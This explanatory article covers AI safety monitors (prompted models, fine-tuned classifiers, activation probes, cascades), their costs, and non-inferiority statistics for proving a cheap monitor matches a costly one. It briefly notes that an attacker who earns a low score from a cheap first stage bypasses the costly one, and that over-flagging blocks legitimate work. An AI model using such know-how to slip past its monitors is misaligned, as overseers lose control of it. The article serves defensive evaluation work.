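# Demonstrating that a cheaper AI safety monitor is as good as a costly one

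## Safety monitors for AI systems and the pressure to make them cheaper

A safety monitor reads the inputs or outputs of a deployed AI model and flags those that may be harmful. Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers keep finding jailbreaks, which are wordings that get past this training. A monitor is a second line of defence. Many of the monitors that developers have publicly described flag help with biological or chemical weapons and with cyberattacks. Newer ones also watch AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) for unauthorised actions.

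Many monitors are themselves language models, and running a second language model on every conversation is expensive. Developers have therefore begun to replace or supplement them with much smaller classifiers. Developers who make that switch are claiming that the cheap monitor is as good as the costly one, or close enough. This is hard to prove because the usual statistical test can detect a difference but cannot show that two things are the same. Medical researchers faced the same problem decades ago and developed non-inferiority and equivalence trials to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment worked about as well as the standard one.

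### How a monitor works

When a user sends a message and the AI model starts to answer, the monitor takes the message, the answer or both as input and computes a score for how suspicious the conversation is. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses scores from 1 to 10, averaged over several runs of the same monitor. If the score reaches a threshold the developer chose beforehand, the monitor flags the conversation. A low threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent users, so the paper treats the threshold as a setting that developers can adjust according to how many false alarms their reviewers have time for.

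The response to a flag depends on the product. The simplest is a refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a system that pauses an answer midway when a classifier on the model's internal activity raises an alarm. A separate check then examines the content, and the system either blocks the answer or lets it continue. For a later model, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a flag for unauthorised behaviour can pause an agent's task until the user has reviewed the next action, or stop the task if the customer is using the API. Other monitors review sessions after they end. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes one that does this for the company's own coding agents and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers.

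Flagging harmless conversations also causes problems. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. In *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a writer for Understanding AI reports that asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" made the system switch to a weaker model.

### Kinds of monitor, from costly to cheap

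The most expensive kind of monitor is a prompted language model. The developer writes an instruction, appends the conversation to it, and sends both to a general-purpose model, which returns a verdict. This needs no training, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that it could double the cost of a service if the monitor is about as capable as the model it monitors. The cost also depends on how much the monitor reads and how often. Some of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested read only the agent's latest message. Others reread the whole conversation each time a message arrives, and one makes two calls per message, the first to extract relevant quotations and the second to score them.

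A fine-tuned classifier is usually a smaller language model that developers have trained further for this one job. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-known example. Anthropic trained them on conversations that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

A probe is far smaller. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in one layer after another. The simplest probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. To find the weights, developers run labelled harmful and harmless conversations through the model, save the activations and fit the probe to the labels. They then need to combine the token scores into one score for each conversation. A plain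 average works badly on long inputs, because thousands of harmless tokens outweigh one dangerous paragraph. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, instead keep a running average that gives half the weight to the newest token's score and half to all the earlier ones, and use the highest value it reaches as the conversation's score.

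The same researchers also tried an intermediate approach, retraining only the last layer of the large model as a classifier and reusing all the computation from the layers below it.

A cascade combines two monitors. The cheap one screens everything and passes only part of the traffic to the costly one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues studied a version with one threshold, in which conversations that score below it are treated as harmless and the costly monitor judges the rest. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their cheap monitor, a probe, decides the cases with clearly low or clearly high scores, and the costly one, a language model, reads only those in between. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because users never notice that a second monitor has read their conversation. Misses are more serious, because if an attacker can get a low score from the cheap monitor,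 the conversation never reaches the costly one.

### What monitoring costs

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. They assume 0.1% for a probe, but only as an illustration, because the true figure depends on confidential details of Anthropic's models. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation of Anthropic's production system added 23.7% to computing costs, and its successor, a cascade that starts with a probe, adds roughly 1%.

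*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the compute per token of a probe and a small external monitor, using Google's open Gemma 3 models as an example. A probe on all layers needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation. With the paper's figures of 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, that is 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter, so an external monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion per token, around 21,000 times as many as the probe.

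A cascade costs C₁ + f × C₂, where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless traffic that goes on to the second. (Harmful traffic is too rare to affect the total.) The figures in *Constitutional Classifiers++* fit this formula well. In an earlier cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the second stage on everything. With a nearly free probe as the first stage and 5.5% of traffic passed on, the total falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's cost, which matches the saving the paper reports. The new cascade costs about a fortieth as much as the older single classifier that read every exchange, partly because of a newer second-stage model and better engineering.

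*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports a cost of $0.017 per 1,000 queries for a monitor that runs on GPT-4o-mini and $0.223 for one that runs on the larger GPT-4.1. At a billion queries a day, the GPT-4.1 monitor would cost about $223,000 a day. It is also slower. A verdict typically took 1.15 seconds, compared with 0.67 seconds from the smaller model, which matters if the user sees nothing until the monitor has finished.

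Probes add very little computation because they read activations that the monitored model has to compute anyway to answer. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found that reading out the activations caused no detectable delay for single requests and a 0.067% delay for requests in batches of eight, excluding the probe's own computation. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, ran 1,000 very small monitors of this type at once and kept 97–98% of the model's normal throughput. This advantage disappears when the activations come from a different model. One experiment in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) replayed the conversations of small models through a separate 32-billion-parameter model to probe it, which requires a full extra run of the large model.

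### Detection rates, false alarms and AUROC

Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless conversations and tries three thresholds. The numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Detection rate | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 10 | 70% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 85 | 100 | 85% | 15% | 1% |
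| 0.4 | 95 | 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 10% |

The detection rate is the share of harmful conversations that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share that it doesn't flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags.

The chance that a flag is correct depends on how common misuse is, even though these rates do not. At the middle threshold, the test produces 185 flags, of which 85 are correct. Misuse is much rarer in real traffic than in the test. If the same 100 harmful conversations were mixed with a million harmless ones, the monitor would raise 10,000 false alarms along with its 85 correct flags, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Researchers therefore often fix an acceptable false-alarm rate and compare detection rates at that level. Pramod and colleagues set the limit at 10%. Commercial services have to be far stricter. The production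 system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05% of queries in live traffic.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Each row of the table is one point on the curve. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes it in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

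AUROC can mislead badly for safety monitors. False-alarm rates between 0 and 1% take up a hundredth of the horizontal axis of the ROC curve, so performance there can change the area by at most 0.01. One monitor could catch nearly every harmful conversation in that range and another nearly none, and both could still have AUROCs of 0.99 or better. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues avoid this problem by using a logarithmic axis and measuring the area only between false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 10%.

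### Two statistical ideas

A test set is a sample of the conversations a monitor might check, and another sample would give a somewhat different result. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If a monitor catches 85 of 100 harmful conversations, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 77% to 91%. If it catches 850 of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 83% to 87%. The "95%" means that if researchers repeated the test many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

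A null hypothesis is the assumption that researchers try to refute with a statistical test. In most studies, it is that the two things being compared do not differ. The researchers calculate how likely a difference at least as large as the one they observed would be if the assumption were true, and they reject the assumption if that probability is low, by convention below 5%. If the probability is higher, they have failed to refute the assumption, but they have not confirmed it, because a small test will often miss a real difference.

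### What "as good" can mean

The costly monitor is the standard for judging a cheaper replacement, but it also makes mistakes. OpenAI reports that the layered system around GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a deliberately hard test set. The cheaper monitor therefore does not have to be perfect. What evidence would justify using it in place of the costly one?

Published comparisons of cheaper and costlier monitors often use phrases that can mean three quite different things. Kramár and colleagues write that their best probes have "comparable performance" to language-model monitors, but warn that the uncertainty is wide. In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) write that their small probes "match or beat" specialised classifiers with 8 billion parameters at judging prompts in several languages.

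A test that finds no significant difference between two monitors does not show that they are equally good. Suppose the costly monitor catches 90 of 100 harmful conversations and the cheap one catches 85 of another 100. A standard test does not reject the null hypothesis of no difference, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from the cheap monitor being 4 percentage points better to its being 14 points worse. With fewer conversations, the interval would be wider and the test would be even more likely to find no significant difference.

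Another claim is that the cheap monitor is better than no monitor. This can be well supported without showing that the cheap monitor is as good as the costly one. Anthropic found that its first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86%, on an unguarded model, to 4.4%. A cheap substitute that cut it to 20% would also be a large improvement over no monitor, but it would let through more than four times as many attacks as the monitor it replaced.

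To justify replacing the costly monitor, a developer has to show that any loss in performance is small. This requires setting a margin in advance, which is the limit on how large a loss still counts as "as good". The null hypothesis is now that the cheap monitor is worse by at least the margin, and the developer needs data that reject it. With a margin of 5 points, the comparison of 90 with 85 fails because its interval includes losses of up to 14 points.

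## How non-inferiority and equivalence tests work

To justify replacing the costly monitor, a developer has to change the null hypothesis from "no difference" to "the cheaper monitor is worse by at least the margin". The arithmetic hardly changes, but a lack of data, which helps the cheaper monitor in the ordinary test, now counts against it.

### Why a small test never finds a difference

Suppose a developer runs both monitors on the same five harmful conversations. The costly monitor catches all five and the cheap one catches none. If the two were equally good, then for each conversation that only one of them caught, either monitor would be equally likely to be the one that caught it, like a coin toss. Five tosses come out all heads or all tails with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. That is above the conventional 5% threshold, so the test does not reject the assumption of no difference.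 Five cases cannot produce a more lopsided result, so a developer who tests only five can truthfully report "no significant difference" however bad the cheap monitor is.

Larger tests have the same weakness in a milder form. If the 90% and 85% in the earlier example were the monitors' true detection rates, a standard test of that size would miss the gap about four times in five. Noisy measurements have the same effect as small samples. *Statistical method for the determination of equivalence of automated test procedures*, which compares automated and manual testing of medicinal tablets, points out that when the aim is to show agreement, samples with large standard deviations are more likely to pass the usual t-test.

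In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) notes that many computer science and engineering papers face this problem because they claim the same accuracy with less computation.

### Reversing the burden of proof

Let d be the cheap monitor's true detection rate minus the costly monitor's, so d is negative when the cheap monitor catches less. Let Δ (delta) be the margin. Researchers can test three pairs of hypotheses.

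| Question | Null hypothesis, assumed until the data refute it | Alternative, which the data may establish |
|---|---|---|
| Do the monitors differ? | d = 0 | d ≠ 0 |
| Is the cheap monitor non-inferior? | d ≤ −Δ | d > −Δ |
| Are the monitors equivalent? | d ≤ −Δ or d ≥ Δ | −Δ < d < Δ |

To test non-inferiority, researchers take the observed difference, add the margin and divide by the standard error, which is the typical size of the error that comes from testing on a sample:

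z = (observed difference + Δ) / standard error

If z is above 1.96, they reject the null hypothesis and conclude that the cheap monitor is non-inferior. A cheap monitor that is worse by exactly the margin passes this test by luck about 2.5% of the time, and one worse by more than the margin passes even less often.

A small test has a large standard error, which makes z small, so the developer cannot reject the null hypothesis and keeps the costly monitor. This outcome does not show that the cheap monitor is inferior, and a larger test might still show that it is good enough.

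Non-inferiority is usually the right claim for detection rates, because nobody objects if the replacement catches more misuse than the original. Equivalence matters when a deviation in either direction does harm. For example, too much of a generic drug's active substance in the blood can be as dangerous as too little, and generic-drug regulators were among the first to need an equivalence test.

### Generic drugs and the two one-sided tests

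A company that wants to sell a generic drug shows that the body absorbs the generic much as it absorbs the original, rather than repeating the original clinical trials. *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* describes the standard study. Between 18 and 60 healthy volunteers take both products, with a pause in between for the first drug to leave the body. Half start with the generic and half with the original. Researchers draw blood several times after each dose and compare the drug concentrations.

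In the 1980s, many companies analysed these studies with the "power approach", as Schuirmann (1987) calls it in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*. They ran an ordinary test of no difference at the 5% level. If it found no significant difference, they estimated the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a difference large enough to matter. If the estimate was at least 80%, they declared the products equivalent. The 80% requirement stopped companies from passing just by running tiny studies.

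Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, showed that it leads to absurd conclusions. In one of his examples, two products count as equivalent if their averages differ by less than 20 units. Two studies observe a difference of 10 units, but the second measures it three times as precisely.

| Observed difference | Standard error | Power approach | Two one-sided tests |
|---|---|---|---|
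| 10 | 6 | Equivalent | Equivalence not shown |
| 10 | 2 | Equivalence not shown | Equivalent |

The precise study estimates the true difference at about 6 to 14 units, well inside the limit of 20. It still fails the power approach because it detected a difference. The imprecise study passes, although the true difference could plausibly be more than 20 units.

The power approach also has an unpredictable error rate. Many of its users believed it would wrongly declare equivalence at most 5% of the time. Schuirmann calculated a maximum of 6.0% for a small study and 9.6% for a larger one, and this maximum approaches 20% as studies grow.

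The procedure in the last column is TOST, short for two one-sided tests. It splits the question of equivalence into two:

1. Test the hypothesis that the new product is lower than the old one by Δ or more. Reject it if (observed difference + Δ) / standard error is large enough.
2. Test the hypothesis that the new product is higher by Δ or more. Reject it if (Δ − observed difference) / standard error is large enough.

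Researchers conclude that the products are equivalent only if they reject both hypotheses. The first step alone is a non-inferiority test.

TOST needs no correction for running two tests. Statisticians usually demand stronger evidence from each test because running two raises the chance of a false positive. In TOST, however, the true difference cannot be both below −Δ and above Δ, so when the products are not equivalent, only one of the two hypotheses is true. Researchers can wrongly declare equivalence only if they reject that hypothesis, and the chance of this is at most 5% if they run each test at the 5% level.

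### Reading the result from a confidence interval

Researchers can get the same results from a confidence interval without computing z. They conclude non-inferiority if the whole interval lies above −Δ, and equivalence if it lies between −Δ and Δ. Krishnamachari recommends this method to engineers and gives the example of a lightweight scheduling program that uses 40% less computing than a heavier one. The margin is 2% of average delay, and the 95% interval for the difference in delay runs from −1.1% to +1.4%. The whole interval is within the margin, so the claim of equal performance holds.

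The width of the interval has to match the error rate of the test, and this has led to two conventions that are easy to confuse. A 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end. Each of the two tests in TOST concerns only one end, so running both at the 5% level gives the same answer as checking whether a 90% interval fits inside the limits. Generic-drug studies use this version. *Evaluation of drug interactions of saxagliptin with sildenafil in healthy volunteers* states the usual criterion, that the 90% interval for the ratio of the two products must fall between 80% and 125%. (The limits look lopsided but are symmetrical for ratios, since 1/0.8 = 1.25.)

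In its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which does not cover generic-drug absorption studies, the European Medicines Agency asks for 95% intervals. These leave out 2.5% at each end, so the chance of wrongly concluding non-inferiority is 2.5%. The agency applies the same error rate to claims that a new treatment is better than an old one. A 95% interval is about a fifth wider than a 90% interval from the same data, so some results that pass with a 90% interval fail with a 95% interval.

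### A worked example with 1,000 harmful cases

A developer runs both monitors on the same 1,000 harmful conversations. The costly monitor catches 900 and the cheap one 890.

| | Cheap monitor catches it | Cheap monitor misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly monitor catches it | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Costly monitor misses it | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

The 860 cases that both monitors catch and the 70 that both miss contribute nothing to the difference. It comes from the 40 cases that only the costly monitor catches and the 30 that only the cheap one catches: (30 − 40) / 1,000 = −0.010, or −1.0 percentage points. For paired results like these, the standard error is

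√(40 + 30 − (40 − 30)²/1,000) / 1,000 = √69.9 / 1,000 ≈ 0.0084

or 0.84 points. The 95% interval is −1.0 ± 1.96 × 0.84, which runs from about −2.6 to +0.6 points.

McNemar's test is the usual test of no difference for paired yes-or-no results. Here it compares the 40 with the 30. If the monitors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The test therefore finds no significant difference, and many researchers would call the monitors comparable on that basis.

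With a margin of 2 points, however, the developer cannot claim non-inferiority. The 95% interval extends down to −2.6, so a loss of more than 2 points is plausible. The formula gives z = (−1.0 + 2.0) / 0.84 ≈ 1.2, well below the required 1.96. With a margin of 3 points, z is about 2.4 and the cheap monitor passes. It also passes the equivalence test, since the upper end of the interval is far below +3. With a margin of 2.5 points, the monitor passes if the developer uses the 90% interval, which ends at −2.4, but fails with the 95% interval, which extends past the margin.

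The margin has to be fixed before anyone sees the data, because a developer who saw these results first could pick a margin of 3 and announce success. For the same reason, the European Medicines Agency rarely accepts a switch to non-inferiority after a trial designed to show superiority has begun. Researchers in such a trial probably won't have set a suitable margin in advance, and any margin they choose later may reflect the results.

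Running both monitors on the same conversations also gave the developer a narrower interval. If the monitors had caught 900 and 890 cases in two separate sets of 1,000, the standard error would have been about 1.37 points and the interval would have run from −3.7 to +1.7. The cheap monitor would have failed at a margin of 3 points as well. Some conversations are hard for both monitors and others are easy for both, and a paired test removes this shared variation.

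An ordinary test and a non-inferiority test have different null hypotheses, and *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* notes that researchers who run both may reject both, neither, or just one. All four combinations appear if the developer repeats the test with 10,000 conversations and every count in the table grows tenfold. The difference is still −1.0 points, but the interval narrows to between −1.5 and −0.5.

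| Harmful cases | 95% interval (points) | Margin (points) | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.6 to +0.6 | 2 | No | Not shown |
| 1,000 | −2.6 to +0.6 | 3 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 1 | Yes | Not shown |

In the third row, the data show that the cheap monitor is worse than the costly one, but it is still non-inferior because the developer decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 2 points and the data rule out a loss that large. In the smaller test, the data could not show whether the cheap monitor was worse, and it was not shown to be non-inferior at the same margin.

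### Three rules for releasing a replacement

The choice of test has large practical consequences when a developer uses it to decide whether to release something. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare three rules for replacing an AI model with an updated version. The rules work in the same way for monitors:

- **Point estimate.** Release the candidate if the observed loss is no larger than the margin.
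- **No detected harm.** Release it unless the data show that the loss exceeds the margin. In terms of intervals, the upper end must reach at least −Δ.
- **Non-inferiority.** Release it only if the data show that the loss is within the margin. The lower end of the interval must be at least −Δ.

Zhang and colleagues calculate what happens when a candidate is truly much worse. In a version of their example for monitors, the cheap monitor's catch rate is 20 points below the costly one's, the margin is 5 points, and the standard error is 10 points, as it might be in a small test. The observed difference then follows a bell curve centered on −20 points. With one-sided tests at the 5% level, each end of the interval lies 1.645 × 10, or about 16.4 points, from the observed difference.

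Under the no-detected-harm rule, the developer releases the cheap monitor whenever the observed loss is smaller than 5 + 16.4 = 21.4 points. The true loss is 20 points, so this happens with probability 0.558. Under the non-inferiority rule, the cheap monitor has to outperform the costly one in the test by at least 16.4 − 5 = 11.4 points, which happens with probability 0.00083, or about once in 1,200 tests. The point-estimate rule requires an observed loss of 5 points or less, which happens with probability of about 0.067.

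These probabilities depend on the test's precision. The next table varies the standard error while keeping the true loss at 20 points and the margin at 5.

| Standard error | Point estimate | No detected harm | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.1% | 8.8% | less than 0.001% |
| 10 points | 6.7% | 55.8% | 0.08% |
| 20 points | 22.7% | 81.5% | 0.8% |

Under every rule, a less precise test makes it easier for a monitor whose loss exceeds the margin to pass. Only the non-inferiority rule keeps the chance of releasing such a monitor below 5%, however imprecise the test is. Under the no-detected-harm rule, that chance rises towards 95% as the test becomes less precise, so a developer following that rule would have a reason to test as little as possible.

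Zhang and colleagues also simulated a candidate whose loss was slightly too large, 0.022 against a tolerance of 0.020, with 512 test examples. In 20,000 trials, the no-detected-harm rule released it 92.7% of the time, the point-estimate rule 41.2% and an exact non-inferiority test 2.9%. When the rules were applied to 32 subgroups of the data, one of which had the excessive loss, the no-detected-harm rule released the candidate 99.7% of the time, because correcting for 32 tests made harm harder to detect in any one subgroup.

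The drawback of this protection is that the non-inferiority rule also rejects good candidates when there is little data. With a standard error of 10 points and a margin of 5, a cheap monitor that is exactly as good as the costly one passes only about 13% of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on public digits data, the rule kept the old model in every run because the tests had too little power.

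### A cheaper way to read mammograms

Researchers have already tested this kind of replacement in breast-cancer screening. In many European countries, two radiologists read every mammogram. This catches more cancers than a single reading, but it takes a lot of time from radiologists, who are in short supply. Two Swedish studies used non-inferiority tests to check whether AI could take over some of the reading.

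The MASAI trial used AI to decide how much human attention each scan needed, much as a cascade of monitors does. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how they randomly assigned women at four screening sites to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one, who could see the score. The system also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring scans. Unlike in a cascade, a radiologist read even the lowest-scoring scans.

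The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Some of these tumours are new, but others were already visible on the scan, so the rate is a rough measure of what the readers missed. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers than in the control group, weighing extra cancers against the work saved for radiologists. They also planned a safety check after 80,000 women, when they could stop the trial if the AI-supported group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The detection rate was 6.1, against 5.1 in the control group, and the AI-supported group needed 44.3% fewer readings.

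*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final result for 105,934 women, 19 of whom were excluded from the analysis. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). Because more interval cancers are worse, non-inferiority requires the upper end of the interval to be below 1.20. It was 1.18, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior.

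The result was close, though. Interval cancers are rare, and the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* imply only about 82 cases among 53,043 women with AI support and 93 among 52,872 without. The AI-supported group needed a somewhat lower rate than the control group to pass, because with equal rates a confidence interval of the same relative width would have reached about 1.34, too high to show non-inferiority.

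The trial does not show that AI support prevents interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1 and an ordinary test gives p = 0.41. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless presents the result as a 12% reduction. A secondary outcome provides firmer evidence of a benefit. According to Gommers and colleagues, AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers and standard reading 73.8%, a statistically significant difference, while both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

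The other study, ScreenTrustCAD, had a paired design. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI system independently read the scans of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. If any of the three flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to call the woman back. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found. Their margin was a 15% relative reduction in detected cancers, so the lower end of the 95% interval for the ratio of detected cancers had to be above 0.85.

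| Readers | Cancers detected | Ratio to two radiologists (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | – | Reference |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1.04 (1.00 to 1.09) | Non-inferior, and superior |
| AI alone | 246 | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04) | Non-inferior |

The last row comes closest to replacing a costly monitor, although radiologists still discussed every scan that the AI flagged. This result depended on pairing. If the 246 and 250 cancers had come from two separate groups of the same size, the interval would have been about 0.83 to 1.17, and AI alone would have failed at the 15% margin.

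The paired design could not show how many cancers all three readers missed, because women whom all three cleared had no biopsy. Following the women for longer would not fully solve this. Every woman went through the same combined process, so the researchers could not compare the rates of later interval cancers between reading strategies. The MASAI researchers could make that comparison because they had kept the groups separate, but they needed almost twice as many women and still obtained a much wider confidence interval.

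## Choosing the outcome on which two monitors are compared

A non-inferiority test supports a claim only about the outcome that the researchers compared. ScreenTrustCAD compared how many cancers readers detected and MASAI compared interval cancers, and passing one test would not have guaranteed passing the other. Developers who compare monitors have to decide what counts as a correct verdict, whether to compare scores or alarms, what counts as one false alarm, and whether to test a monitor alone or as part of a larger system. These choices can change whether the cheaper monitor passes.

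### Agreement and accuracy

The easiest test of a cheap monitor is to run it on past traffic and count how often its verdict matches the costly one's. This requires no human labels, but a monitor with almost any detection rate could have a high rate of agreement.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations, 50 are harmful, and two monitors are candidates to replace the costly one. Monitor A flags only conversations that the costly monitor also flags, and monitor B makes no mistakes.

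| | Costly monitor | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged (of 50) | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless conversations flagged (of 950) | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Same verdict as the costly monitor | – | 95% | 95% |
| Also flags what the costly monitor flags (of 80) | – | 38% | 50% |
| Also clears what the costly monitor clears (of 920) | – | 100% | 99% |

Monitor A misses 40 of the 50 harmful conversations but still agrees with the costly monitor 95% of the time. Monitor B classifies every conversation correctly, but its agreement rate is no higher because it disagrees wherever the costly monitor was wrong. A developer who required 96% agreement would reject both.

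High agreement is easy to reach when harmful cases are rare. *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output* (Biswas, 2016) gives a medical example in which 5% of people have a disease, so a test that returns a negative result for everyone is right 95% of the time. Anthropic's production system flags about 0.05% of live queries, so a monitor that never flagged anything would agree with it 99.95% of the time.

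A judge can agree with human labels on most responses and still miss unsafe ones. In a small pilot for *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a language model judge matched the author's safety-risk labels on 72.2% of 54 responses but flagged none of the 11 that the author considered risky. Labelling every response "no risk" would have matched 79.6% of them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a much better judge, which agreed with human annotators on 93% of 200 responses, but 13 of its 14 errors were unsafe responses that it called safe.

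The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with the same problem when a manufacturer compares a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves the terms sensitivity (the detection rate) and specificity (the share of healthy people whom the test clears) for comparisons with a reference standard, meaning the best available method of establishing who has the condition. If the older test is not a reference standard, the manufacturer should report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead. These measures, shown in the last two rows of the table, reveal the weakness of monitor A, whose 95% falls to 38%, but the perfect monitor gets only 50%. The FDA warns that statistics alone cannot show whether the new test or the old one is to blame for poor agreement.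 Biswas, who worked at the FDA, accepts that very high agreement may indicate non-inferiority, but only if the older device is already known to perform acceptably.

Agreement also changes with the mix of cases. In the FDA's main example, 51 of 220 people have the condition and positive agreement is 90.9%. With four times as many healthy people, positive agreement drops to 76.8%, although both tests perform as before. Agreement measured on a test set where half the cases are harmful therefore does not apply to live traffic, which has a different mix.

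Developers might try to save money by having experts label only the conversations on which the monitors disagree. The FDA advises against estimating a diagnostic test's accuracy this way. In its example, two tests disagree about 9 people, and the new test is right about 8 of them according to the reference standard. If the manufacturer assumes that both tests were right wherever they agreed, the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 people with the condition, or 98%. It actually detects 44 of 51, or 86%, mainly because both tests missed the same six people. Labeling the disagreements shows which monitor caught more harmful conversations, but each monitor's detection rate also depends on how many both missed. The FDA therefore recommends applying the reference standard to a random sample of the agreements too, and adjusting the estimates for the sampling.

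Independent labels matter most when the cheap monitor was trained on the verdicts of a costly one. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes small classifiers trained on the verdicts of Llama Guard 3, a safety model with 8 billion parameters. Llama Guard itself scored only 0.517 out of 1 on a separate benchmark that it had not labelled. The score is macro-F1, which combines misses and false alarms and averages them over the categories of harm. A perfect copy of Llama Guard would have scored 1 against Llama Guard's own labels and 0.517 against the independent ones.

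Labels from other language models are only partly independent of the monitors being compared. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models rated the severity of failures in 2,904 coding sessions, and a more elaborate pipeline of several models produced the reference ratings. Claude Opus 4.8's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.93 with Claude Sonnet 5's, while no model's ratings had a correlation above 0.90 with the reference. Models from the same developer also tended to make the same mistakes. If the reference labels come from the same model family as the costly monitor, the comparison may be biased against a cheap monitor from another family. Apollo Research acknowledges that its set-up is circular, though its staff agreed with the pipeline in 99 of the 100 cases they checked by hand.

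Even with accurate labels, two monitors can have the same detection rate and catch different conversations. Biswas gives an extreme case in which one test is positive for 19 people and the other for 18 different people. McNemar's test shows no difference (p = 1), even though the two tests never agree. A developer whose monitors disagreed like this would want to know which one catches the more dangerous requests.

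### Ranking cases and raising alarms

Many comparisons of monitors use AUROC, which covers every possible threshold, but a deployed monitor raises alarms at only one. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud examines how poorly a monitor that ranks well can perform as an alarm. Gao proposes an Operational Validity Contract, a list of eight things researchers should settle before making any claim about a monitor. One experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an AI agent reads.

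| Part of the contract | What researchers specify | Choice for AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the monitor predicts | Whether the agent carries out the planted instruction |
| Observability | What a text-based monitor could read at that moment | Everything visible up to the planted instruction |
| Identity | Which cases are too similar to appear in both training and test data | Cases with the same user task |
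| Timing | When the monitor reads, relative to the action | At the agent's first request after the planted instruction |
| Unit | What one alarm counts against | A case, which the agent attempts ten times |
| Comparator | The rival monitor | A text classifier combined with forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model |
| Calibration | The data and rule that set the threshold | 100 separate cases with safe attempts |
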